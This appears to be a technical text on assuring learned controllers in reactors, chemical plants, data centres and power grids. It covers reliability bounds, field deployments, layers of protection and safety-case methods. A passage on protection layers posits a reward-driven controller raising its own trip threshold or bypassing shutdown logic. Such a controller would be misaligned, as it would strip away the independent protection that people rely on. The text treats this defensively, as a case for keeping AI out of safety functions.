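If neither system can reach one failure in 10 million demands alone, multiplying their failure probabilities to reach that figure can badly understate the chance that both fail. Suppose two systems each fail on one demand in 1,000. If all the failures occur among the hardest 1% of demands, each system fails on 10% of those. If they fail independently within that group, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one demand in 10,000. Multiplying their overall failure probabilities gives one in a million. Littlewood and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding a second software system improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten.

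Littlewood's work on Sizewell B led him to a way round this problem, which he and Rushby later developed. The secondary system was so simple that it might contain no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call a system perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. Let p be the probability that the primary system fails on a random demand, and q the probability that the backup is imperfect. Their argument, leaving aside hardware breakdowns, goes as follows:

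- The two systems fail together only if the primary fails and the backup is imperfect.
- Assume the worst, that an imperfect backup fails every time the primary does.
- Then the probability that both fail is at most the probability that the primary fails and the backup is imperfect.
- If p and q are known, learning that the backup has a fault somewhere does not change the probability that the primary fails on this particular demand. The probability of both is therefore p × q.

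The problem of hard demands disappears because the backup as a whole is either perfect or imperfect, and this does not change from one demand to the next. If p is one in 1,000 and q is one in 100, the probability that the protection fails is at most one in 100,000.

This lets engineers use a proof in a probability calculation. A proof that the backup meets its specification lowers q, but not to zero, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for a thoroughly verified system, though they admit that nobody has experience in judging such probabilities. If the backup fails even once in the final tests, nobody can still claim it is perfect, and they say the engineers must then replace all of it.

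The values of p and q are uncertain, and the uncertainties can be linked. Suppose the same company built both systems, and an assessor thinks it equally likely that the company is good or poor. If it is good, p is 0.0002 and q is 0.002; if it is poor, both are nine times higher. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, which multiply to one in 100,000, but the correct average of p × q is 1.64 in 100,000. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues study this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

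One way to avoid it is to multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% sure that p is below one in 10,000, and 90% sure that q is below one in 10,000, can be at least 85% sure that the protection fails on less than one demand in 100 million. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to a doubt of at most 15% about that very small figure.

A backup can also cause unnecessary shutdowns, since either system can trip the reactor when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby include these in a separate risk calculation, where a simple backup again has an advantage because it may be perfect, and a perfect backup never trips without cause.

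The bound can be applied even if nobody can explain how the primary system works, because engineers can estimate p by testing. In principle, the primary system could therefore be a learned component. The 1998 study group still advised against neural networks in high-integrity systems, because their behaviour can be unpredictable and hard to validate.

### Errors that both systems share

The product p × q does not cover a mistake that defeats both systems. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such shared errors and assume that, if one exists, the protection fails on every demand. The bound becomes

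C + (1 − C) × p × q.

The table shows the effect with p at one in 1,000.

| Shared error, C | Imperfect backup, q | Bound on failures per 100,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 101 |

Littlewood and Rushby suggest the values in the second row for a well-designed system, which give a bound of about two in 100,000. Making the backup a hundred times more trustworthy, as in the third row, only halves the bound. In the last row, the bound is slightly above the primary system's own failure probability, so the backup contributes almost nothing.

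A passenger jet's fuel system shows how a shared error can defeat a separate warning. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, with the one judged healthier in command. That computer generated the right commands but could not send them, because of a fault that the health check did not consider. A separate device monitored the fuel and could have warned the crew, but another computer discarded its warnings unless both control computers had failed. Both the control system and its backup were disabled because the designers had misjudged what counted as a healthy computer. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

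A wrong physical model could do the same to a reactor. Suppose a simulation predicts that after a certain small leak, the coolant pressure will fall from 155 bar to below 130 bar within a minute. The designers set both protection systems to trip at 130 bar. In the real reactor, the pressure levels off at 135 bar, so neither system trips. The proof for the backup is still valid, since it covers only whether the backup trips below 130 bar. The primary system has passed every test, because the test pressures came from the same simulation.

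If there is one chance in 1,000 that the simulation is wrong in this way, C is one in 1,000 and the last row of the table applies. That is pessimistic, because it assumes that the protection fails on every demand if the simulation is wrong. If such leaks make up only 1% of demands, the error adds about one failure in 100,000 demands. But this lower figure is reliable only if the share of leaks is known and the simulation is right about all the other faults.

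The assessor has to judge C mostly from engineering knowledge, because the tests and proofs rely on the same model. According to Littlewood and Rushby, British practice is that nuclear assessors should not claim a probability below one in 100,000 for common-cause faults. They suggest the same value for C, partly so that it also covers any remaining link between beliefs about the two systems.

Engineers can reduce C by making the backup rely on different physical quantities. In the leak example, a backup that measured the water level might have tripped the reactor even though the pressure stayed above 130 bar. Using different technology helps with other errors, such as a software fault shared by both systems. Hard wiring removes that risk, and ONR's review of Rolls-Royce's small reactor design describes a hard-wired protection system as up-to-date good practice. However, a hard-wired switch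 set to 130 bar would also miss the leak.

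## Learning controllers that already run industrial plants

Learned controllers already set temperatures, flows and valve positions in working plants. The companies that run them limit what the controllers can do and keep the old controls ready. Hazardous plants also have independent trips, which shut equipment down whatever the controllers command. The companies offer neither a proof that the controllers are safe nor a figure for how often they go wrong.

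### Cooling data centres and commercial buildings

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a program that recommended settings for data-centre cooling. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that applies the settings itself. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use, and the program picks those predicted to use the least energy within its safety limits.

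The program discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits the operators wrote. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen command against a separate set of limits. Google also confined the program to a narrow operating range, which reduces the savings, and operators can return to the old rules at any time. Google says that after nine months of operation, the system used about 30% less energy per unit of cooling than before. This is a before-and-after comparison, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of the reduction.

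In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues ran a better-controlled trial with a similar algorithm. They worked with the equipment supplier Trane at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one alternated daily. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these were two field experiments, not a lasting, widespread deployment.

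The controller chooses 12 settings every five minutes, subject to two kinds of limit. Fifty-nine limits apply to the settings themselves, such as a chiller temperature between 40 and 52°F, and a computer can enforce these with certainty. Another 24 apply to the results, such as keeping the water supply at or below 45°F, which the controller has to predict. It averages the predictions of ten neural networks and adds their standard deviation. If the average is 44.2°F, the controller allows the settings when the standard deviation is 0.5°F, for a total of 44.7°F, but rejects them when it is 1°F, for a total of 45.2°F.

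Luo and colleagues say the 24 limits hold only if the prediction model is correct. Early versions were badly wrong in a way that ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal. The rule-based controller had rarely varied its settings, so the networks could predict its results well from the weather and load alone. Their predictions did not depend on the settings, which made the networks useless for choosing between settings. The engineers noticed only when they tested the networks on relationships they already understood, such as that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy.

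A faulty sensor also affected what the controller learned. A chiller's internal sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the water was limited to 45°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it was if the main sensor was right. But if the main sensor read 2°F low, the controller had learned to run the water 2°F too warm.

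Control returns to the old rules automatically if the learned controller breaks a limit by too much or has no permitted setting left. Someone at Trane then has to turn a switch before the learned controller can resume. The controller did run out of permitted settings, because some of the limits contradicted each other. This is a good fallback for a building, where a mistake would probably cause discomfort or waste energy, but a mistake at a chemical plant could do more harm.

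### A distillation column at Yokkaichi

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling point. A plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by JSR and later by ENEOS Materials, uses one to purify butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional automation could not keep the column's liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The control company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning controller to set the valves directly.

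According to Yokogawa (2022), the controller learned on a simulator built from the plant's design information. Engineers then checked its behaviour against past and live operating data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, adds that for six months operators reviewed each recommendation and entered the accepted ones themselves. The controller then ran the valves without a manual takeover for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

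The companies formally adopted it in March 2023, after almost a year of further testing, and by 2026 it had been in use for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable operation through temperature swings of about 40°C and a 40% cut in the steam used to hold the liquid level. This cut was measured against earlier periods of manual control, not by alternating days as in the cooling trial.

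Rule-based limits restrict what the controller can do. The plant's existing alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

Operators can also stop the controller and return to conventional operation. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned during the 35 days to ask whether they were allowed to stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators have since become comfortable with it, and one member of staff calls it "100%" reliable. An override depends on operators recognising a bad command and feeling free to act. Bad commands are harder to recognise when the controller behaves in unfamiliar ways, and operators are less likely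 to check for them after years of good results.

### Wider use in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several learning controllers were jointly running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process removes carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. The companies trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply. Yokogawa reported that the process used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, though a detailed evaluation was still under way.

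In June 2026, Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reported a rival product for the plastics maker Borouge International. On 19 November, Yokogawa (2026) began selling a version of CENTUM, its main plant control system, with AI control as a standard function. Until then, customers had needed a special project or an add-on service to get AI control.

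Other companies use a system that advises operators and leaves the decision to them. In November 2026, Evonik, a German chemical company, described such a system for plants in Marl and Antwerp. Evonik reports that the first applications use about 6% less steam.

The table lists the protections that the companies describe where a learned controller acts directly.

| Protection | Google data centres | Commercial cooling | Yokkaichi column | Fadhili gas plant |
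|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on commands | Yes, in a narrow range | 59 limits on settings | Rule-based limits | None described |
| Allowance for uncertainty | Drops low-confidence actions | Adds one standard deviation | None described | None described |
| Operator override | Yes | Yes | Yes | None described |
| Return to old controls | Yes | Yes, also automatic | Yes | None described |
| Protection outside the AI | Local system checks commands | Building system checks commands | Interlocks and emergency shutdown | Existing safety functions |

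Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that sell or use the systems. A plant that tried a learned controller and turned it off would probably not announce it, so the lack of reported accidents is weak evidence that there were none.

### Layers of protection

Process engineers expect controllers to fail, so they place several independent layers between a fault and an accident: the control system, alarms that call an operator, an automatic trip, and physical devices such as relief valves. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, sets out how owners should decide which layers they need and how reliable a trip has to be. It grades trips by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 trip fails on between one in 10 and one in 100 demands, and each higher level is ten times more reliable. Yokogawa sells a separate safety controller rated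 for SIL 3, which it describes in its brochure as the last line of defence.

Suppose the controller causes one demand in 10 years and the trip fails on one demand in 100. As with the tank's emergency float switch, the accident rate is the product of the two:

0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001 per year,

or once in 1,000 years. As with the primary system at Sizewell B, nobody has to explain how the controller works. But the standard limits the demand rate that an owner may assume. Unless the control system itself meets the standard, its owner may not assume fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years.

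The controller must not be able to change the trip. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026), an essay by a consultant with 45 years in process automation, argues that an AI system may optimise the plant but should never be able to change trip settings, alter shutdown logic or bypass a safeguard: "autonomous systems should never become both optimizer and protector". Otherwise, a controller whose reward rises when the plant runs hotter could raise the temperature at which the trip acts, and one mistake would remove both layers of protection.

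### How a learned controller can raise the accident rate

The figure of one demand in 10 years comes from experience with conventional controls, and a learned controller has no such history. If the Yokkaichi controller's four years "without model-related problems" mean that it never caused a demand, they support a demand rate below about 0.75 per year with 95% confidence. With the same trip, accidents could still happen as often as once in 130 years. Supporting a rate of one demand in 10 years would take 30 years without a demand.

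The record for any one version of a controller is even shorter, because the controllers change. One Yokogawa account says the same model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown, but another says a new version took over in April 2022, after the 35-day trial. The accounts conflict unless they refer to different shutdowns. If the version did change, the trial is evidence about an earlier controller. The commercial cooling controller retrained every day.

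**Running closer to a limit** can also raise the demand rate, and saving energy often involves this. Evonik says plants normally keep a margin to ensure product quality, and that its system saves steam by finding the best balance between steam use and that margin. An optimiser can reduce safety margins in the same way. Suppose a trip acts at 10 bar, and the highest pressure in each hour varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar. If these peaks are independent and normally distributed, an average of 9.58 bar causes a demand about once in nine years, while an average of 9.63 bar causes one about once a year. An increase of 0.05 bar would look harmless on any one day, which is why Koelemij worries about small changes that each seem reasonable but together use up the margin.

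A learned controller may also hold the plant steadier. If it cuts the standard deviation of the pressure from 0.1 to 0.088 bar, the plant can run at 9.63 bar with no more demands than before. Whether the demand rate rises or falls therefore depends on how much closer to the limit the owner runs the plant. At Yokkaichi, the controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the staff hope to reach 2%.

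**New kinds of mistake** can cause an accident even when a trip works as designed. Suppose a vessel overflows at 10 m, and a trip at 9 m closes the supply within two minutes. The designers assumed that at worst one inlet valve would stick open. That would raise the level by 0.4 m per minute, so it would stop no higher than 9.8 m. But a learned controller that can move two valves at once might open both. The level would then rise by 0.8 m per minute, enough to reach 10.6 m before the supply closes. The Yokkaichi staff say that people cannot operate two valves at the same time and that the controller sometimes makes moves "that humans would never think of". Nothing suggests that those moves were dangerous, but a hazard study based on human operators may not have considered them. A fixed rule that prevents both valves from being fully open at once would restore the original assumption, provided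 the AI cannot change the rule.

**A shared sensor** can make the controller and the safety trip fail together. If the sensor reads too low, the controller lets the level rise and the trip never activates.

A wrong plant model affects the trip even if the controller always behaves normally. The 9 m threshold is considered safe only because someone calculated that the level rises by at most 0.4 m per minute. If the true figure with one valve open is 0.55 m per minute, the level reaches 10.1 m. Good control can hide such an error for years, because the trip rarely has to act. A controller trained on a simulator with the same wrong figure would also underestimate how fast the level can rise.

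The table shows how these problems change the original calculation. An uncovered demand is one that the trip cannot stop even when it works.

| Assumption | Demands per year | Chance that the trip does not prevent an accident | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.1 | 1% | 1,000 years |
| More demands | 1 | 1% | 100 years |
| 5% of demands are uncovered | 0.1 | 6% | 170 years |
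| 1% chance that the threshold never works | 0.1 | 2% | 500 years |
| More demands, 5% uncovered | 1 | 6% | 17 years |

A more reliable trip does little about a wrong threshold. If the trip fails on one demand in 1,000, the simple multiplication gives one accident in 10,000 years, but a 1% chance of a wrong threshold raises that to one in about 900 years. The owner would gain more by checking the threshold against measurements from the plant than by improving the trip.

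### Plants that can stop, and grids that cannot

All these calculations assume that the plant is safe once the trip has acted, which is roughly true for many chemical processes. With the feed shut and the heating off, a column cools, its pressure falls, and the owner loses some production. In other plants, some equipment must keep running. A tripped reactor still needs cooling, and a data centre cannot switch its chillers off while the servers are on, so its fallback is the old controller.

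A power grid as a whole has no such state. The Iberian blackout showed that trips that protect each plant's own equipment can together help bring down the grid.

The accident calculation then needs another term. Suppose again that there is one demand in 10 years and that the trip fails on one in 100. Suppose also that one successful trip in 10 starts a cascade. The rate of serious failures is

0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.0109 per year,

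or once in 92 years. A trip that is ten times more reliable improves this only to once in 99 years, because most of the failures now follow trips that worked. False alarms matter too. In a chemical plant they mainly cost money, but if this trip acts needlessly once in five years, the false trips alone start a cascade every 50 years.

On a grid, it is therefore safer to limit how much the learned controller can change than to rely on stopping it. If the grid can withstand the sudden loss of 1,000 MW, and the controller can change generation by no more than 300 MW, its worst command is smaller than a loss that operators already prepare for. This limit works without any knowledge of how the controller behaves. But it is only safe if the 1,000 MW figure, which comes from a model of the grid, is right, the grid has not just lost a large power station, and the controller acts alone. If 20 companies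 install the same product and it makes the same mistake everywhere, the total change could reach 6,000 MW.

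## How a safety case for an AI component is argued

A 300 MW limit on a learned grid controller is safe only if several conditions hold, some about the grid and some about the other controllers on it. Different people hold the evidence for these conditions, and someone has to judge it all together before the controller goes into service. A safety case sets out the claims and the reasons for believing them in one place.

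The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators had previously relied on compliance with rules. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the owner has to show how the plant meets it. Offshore oil and the railways adopted safety cases after major accidents in the 1980s. Detailed rules tend to fall behind when technology changes quickly, which is one reason for the interest in safety cases for AI.

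### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case for the water tank would contain:

- **Claims**, which are statements that can be true or false, such as "the tank will not overflow in the next 20 years".
- **Context**, which fixes what the claims are about: this tank, on this supply pipe, with a level reading every 5 minutes.
- **Argument**, which explains why smaller claims add up to a larger one. The tank cannot overflow if the shut-off rule is correct, the level never rises faster than 0.125 m per minute, and the inlet closes on command.
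- **Evidence**, such as the proof of the rule, flow measurements and valve tests.
- **Assumptions**, which the engineers accept without arguing for them, for example that the water company will keep to its contracted supply pressure.
- **Defeaters**, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. The level sensor might come loose, for instance.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The main claim, or goal, is a rectangle at the top. An arrow leads down to a parallelogram that describes how the engineers split the goal, such as "consider each way the tank could overflow". The smaller goals sit below it and split again until each branch ends in a circle that names a piece of evidence. Rounded boxes at the side hold the context, and ovals hold the assumptions. A diamond under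 a goal means nobody has argued for that goal yet.

In the tank's diagram, the proof would be one circle under the goal "the shut-off rule is correct". The goal about the inflow would need its own circle, and a reader could easily see if that circle was missing.

### Methods for learned components

Habli and colleagues at York propose a general structure for AI safety cases called BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded), which has four linked arguments. For a grid controller, the ethics argument would weigh safety against other principles, such as fairness in deciding whose supply to cut first in a shortage. The system argument covers the hazards of the whole installation and the measures against them, such as backup equipment and human oversight. The other two arguments cover AI models, one for models trained for a specific purpose and one for general-purpose models such as large language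 models.

The argument for purpose-trained models builds on an earlier York method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Engineers work out what the learned component must do for the whole system to be safe, then justify their training data, test data and performance measures against those requirements. Suppose a controller must behave well when the voltage is high, but only 12 of its 100,000 hours of test data contain high voltage. It could make the wrong decision in all 12 and still be right 99.988% of the time. An AMLAS argument would have to show that the data cover high voltage properly, so the average score would not be enough.

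Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, is stricter about the reasoning. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they generally expect each step to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. Suppose engineers show that the frequency stays safe after the loss of a generator and after a sudden rise in load. To conclude that the frequency is always safe, they also need a side-claim that no other disturbance matters, and a reviewer can challenge that claim.

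Engineers record every defeater (a reason to doubt the argument) in the safety case and either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The argument is finished when nobody can think of new information that would change the conclusion.

Assurance 2.0 also tests whether evidence would fit the opposite claim equally well. Suppose engineers are 80% sure that their grid model is accurate enough, and its predictions match a quiet month of operation. An accurate model would match 95% of the time, but an inaccurate one would match 90% of the time because little happens in such a month. The match raises their confidence only to 81%. If the model instead matched a major disturbance that an inaccurate model would match only 10% of the time, their confidence would rise to 97%.

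### A worked case for a grid controller

Suppose a company wants a learned controller to adjust generators and batteries on a regional grid by up to 300 MW in total. A safety filter backed by a formal proof checks every command. If a monitor detects that the grid no longer meets the proof's assumptions, the conventional controls take over.

This arrangement lets grid operators concentrate on checking the filter. That is useful because manufacturers may refuse to disclose how their controllers work, and operators may be unable to check every new one, as *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) points out. Operators in the United States, Britain and Australia are considering such methods, though it is unclear how far a filter would limit useful services such as frequency support.

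The main claim is that the learned controller will not cause a blackout in its first year. The engineers divide it into six smaller claims:

- **Hazards and specification.** The controller could cause a blackout only by moving the frequency more than 0.5 Hz from nominal.
- **Proof.** The filter prevents this in every behaviour that the plant model allows.
- **Code and design.** The filter that runs on the grid does what the proven design does, and does it on time.
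- **Plant model.** Within the operating envelope, the real grid differs from the model by no more than the margin in the proof. The envelope covers demand between 3,000 and 6,000 MW, with all lines to neighbouring grids in service and at least 2,000 MW of large spinning generators running.
- **Detection.** A monitor detects any departure from the envelope or the model early enough for the grid to recover.
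- **Fallback.** The conventional controls can then keep the grid safe.

The argument does not need all six to be true. Detection and fallback are needed only if the plant model fails, in which case they may still prevent a blackout.

### Hazards, proof and code

The evidence for the specification is a hazard analysis, in which operators and protection engineers list the ways the controller could do harm and compare the list with records of past blackouts. The strongest doubt is that the list may be incomplete. Here it omits high voltage, which brought down the Iberian grid, so the engineers have to add voltage limits to the specification and extend the proof to cover them. They also have to consider hazards that the filter itself creates, such as cutting a battery's output when the grid needs it. Other automatic controllers can create hazards too. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*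 (2026), which concerns communication networks, describes safety as substantially harder to establish when several controllers act independently, because their interactions matter as well as their individual decisions.

Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all failures of modern aircraft to mistakes at this stage, and none to mistakes in checking the software against its requirements. Their example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

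The best protection against an incomplete list is one that does not depend on the list. A civil reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider this argument much stronger than a calculation that such an explosion is improbable. The 300 MW limit is similar because it reduces the harm even from mistakes nobody has thought of.

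The evidence from the proof is a theorem checked by a computer program. The strongest doubt is about its premises, which might contradict each other or rule out dangerous situations without anyone noticing, as in the faulty car model that Selvaraj and colleagues examined. The filter may also need a stronger command than the equipment can deliver. The engineers can reply by proving that an adequate command exists throughout the envelope and by checking that the model allows the disturbances in their records. Little doubt then remains. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a proof that software has no critical defects stronger in principle than statistical testing because it covers all conditions, provided that the doubts about its assumptions have been addressed.

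The code needs three checks, which Bloomfield and Rushby call intent (the design meets the requirements), correctness (the program matches the design) and innocuity (anything else on the computer does no harm). For example, a programmer who needs one function may install a whole library, and the rest of the library then needs checking too. The evidence includes code analysis, a comparison of the installed program with the analysed one, and timing tests.

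Timing is the strongest doubt here, since some steps of Albustami and colleagues' filter took longer than the time available. Assurance 2.0 distinguishes what a test measured from the useful claim that engineers want to draw from it. If no step was late in a million trials, engineers still need a further argument, such as a calculated maximum running time, to claim that no step will ever be late. They also need a safe default command for when the filter's calculation fails. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns that shared memory, power or scheduling can disable a controller and its safeguards together, so the filter should run on its own computer.

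### Whether the plant model is valid

The proof contributes nothing to the claim that the model matches the grid. Engineers have to argue for it from three kinds of evidence.

**Test data** come from experiments, such as disconnecting a generator on purpose and comparing the measured frequency with the predicted one. They are accurate, but operators will not risk a blackout to test a severe disturbance.

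**Operating records** include real disturbances. Suppose the grid has had 60 within the envelope, and the model's error was smaller than the margin each time. If the disturbances were independent, the engineers can be 95% confident that the error would exceed the margin in fewer than about one in 20. To lower that bound to one in 1,000, they would need 2,995 disturbances without an exception, which would take about 250 years at 12 a year. Disturbances used to tune the model shouldn't count, because a tuned model will match them anyway.

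**Expert judgement** has to cover the rest. A specialist can explain why a heavy rotor responds predictably, or identify equipment that might behave differently in a severe disturbance. Such judgement can be good evidence if it rests on well-understood physics, but it is hard to express as a probability.

The strongest doubt is that most of the records are of mild events. Such records can make a wrong model look accurate, as the morning measurement on the western grid did in 1996, and they show a plant's voltage threshold only if the voltage reached it. The engineers can address this doubt by inspecting the settings of every large plant, simulating what happens when each threshold is reached, and narrowing the envelope where they have no evidence. They also need owners to agree to report changes such as firmware updates. Even then, the claim remains a judgement that new evidence could overturn.

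### Leaving the envelope and falling back

The main evidence for the monitor comes from tests in which engineers feed it recorded or artificial disturbances and measure how quickly it reacts. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting false alarms and successful recoveries as well as reaction time, since a system that keeps stopping unnecessarily is of little use.

In the grid with an inertia constant of 4 s, an unexpected deficit of 0.10 per unit pulls the frequency down by 0.625 Hz per second. Suppose the monitor needs 0.2 s to detect the deficit, switching takes 0.1 s, and the batteries need another 0.3 s to respond. In those 0.6 s the frequency falls by 0.375 Hz. The frequency stays within the limit of 0.5 Hz only if it was less than 0.125 Hz below nominal when the deficit began. The engineers have to add this condition to the envelope or find faster equipment.

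The most serious potential weakness in detection is that the monitor relies on the same measurements as the filter, so one faulty meter could mislead both. Using separate instruments would reduce this risk. They don't help when a plant disconnects without warning, so the batteries also need enough spare capacity to cover the largest loss the engineers consider credible.

Years of operating records are good evidence that the conventional controls work in ordinary conditions. But those controls would take over when conditions are unusual, possibly after the learned controller has drained the batteries. The engineers can respond by reserving some energy that the learned controller cannot use, and by switching to the conventional controls regularly to keep the equipment in working order and the operators in practice. This still does not show that the fallback can survive every disturbance, since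 grids under conventional control also have blackouts. The main claim allows for that because it covers only blackouts that the learned controller causes.

### How much the proof contributes

A cautious way to combine the claims is to add up the doubts about them. Suppose the engineers estimate a 5% chance that the grid will depart from the model by more than the margin during the year. They also estimate that, if this happens, there is a 20% chance that the monitor will react too late and a 5% chance that the fallback will fail. The remaining doubt is at most 5% × (20% + 5%), or 1.25%. The table adds this to invented but plausible doubts about the other claims.

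| Version of the case | Specification | Filter design | Code | Model, after detection and fallback | Total doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the proof | 1% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.25% | 2.47% |
| Tests instead of a proof | 1% | 2% | 0.2% | 1.25% | 4.45% |
| A proof beyond any doubt | 1% | 0% | 0.2% | 1.25% | 2.45% |
| Chance of a model failure cut to 1% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.25% | 1.47% |
| No monitor or fallback | 1% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 5% | 6.22% |

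The proof is worth having, since replacing it with tests would nearly double the total doubt. But it covers only one branch of the argument, and a better proof would reduce the total by just 0.02 percentage points. Checking the model or building a better monitor would reduce it far more. The percentages measure doubt, so 2.47% does not mean that one blackout is expected every 40 years.

### What may be claimed for the learned part

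The worked case does not rely on the learned controller being safe. It follows Bloomfield and Rushby, who advise relying on simpler guards, such as the filter, because near-complete understanding of a learned component is infeasible. They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which claims some assurance for the learned component itself because of how its makers trained and tested it. Many systems fall between the two.

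The difference affects how much a trial run can show. By the usual rule of thumb, 1,000 hours without a failure give even odds of another 1,000. If engineers are already 95% confident that a conventional component has no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that the same trial makes another 10,000 failure-free hours likely, which is more than a year. Experience from that year can then support confidence in the next. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this tenfold gain applies to learned components, because nobody can give the reasons that would justify the initial confidence.

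Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, disagree about what to aim for. They include Xiaowei Huang, a specialist in checking neural networks. They think absolute guarantees are infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain, and that a learned model is unlikely ever to be perfect because its failures are so easy to find. They propose a statistical guarantee instead:

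P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is a small error rate and δ is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

Bensalem and colleagues add a monitor that sorts the network's past decisions into groups of similar situations, called boxes. Each box contains either good decisions or bad ones. The monitor accepts a new decision that falls in a good box and rejects one that falls in a bad box. If a good box holds 300 independent past decisions, all correct, engineers can be 95% confident that the error rate inside it is below 1%. A second calculation estimates how often new situations will fall in one of the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two results into a single guarantee for future work.

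An error rate of 1% is far too high for a grid controller with no backup to catch its errors. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so about three a day could be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that future situations resemble past ones, a weakness it shares with the other methods that learn error bounds from data.

This dispute depends mostly on whether a simple guard is possible. A filter can measure frequency and voltage with ordinary instruments, so it needs no AI to tell whether the grid is close to its limits, but a self-driving car has no such instrument for detecting pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards which need AI to perceive their surroundings require both perspectives. For most equipment in power grids and chemical plants, the guard is the better basis for the main safety claim. Statistics on the learned controller can still help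 estimate how often the guard will have to act.

### Criticism of safety cases

People who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service, and they can easily collect evidence in favour and overlook evidence against. Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards of such cases. They recommend independent reviewers and counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe.

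The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case. One caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. He criticised GSN diagrams in particular, because starting with the claim that the aircraft is acceptably safe can turn the argument below it into a "self-fulfilling prophesy" and make its authors overconfident. Some consultants had produced charts several yards long that did little to help people think.

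The size of safety cases is still a problem. A British government taskforce on nuclear regulation reported in November 2025 that they had grown in volume and complexity, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). The taskforce concluded that regulation had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted. Assurance 2.0 could make safety cases even longer, because every recorded doubt and reply adds material. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest hiding resolved doubts until a reader asks for them, and giving users a short summary of the case.

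It is also uncertain whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues support safety cases but acknowledge critics' point that robust evidence is lacking, and say that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible. A proper test would be difficult because major accidents are rare, and because industries often introduced safety cases after a disaster, when they were changing much else as well. Robust evidence is also lacking for the proposed remedies, such as counter-cases.

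### What regulators and standards require

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published joint principles for AI in 2024, which they say are neither requirements nor guidance (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, the paper covers the use of existing safety engineering principles and how to manage a system according to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure.

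British nuclear law sets goals and leaves the methods to the owner, who may use a formal proof as evidence but does not have to. ONR is revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases. It expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

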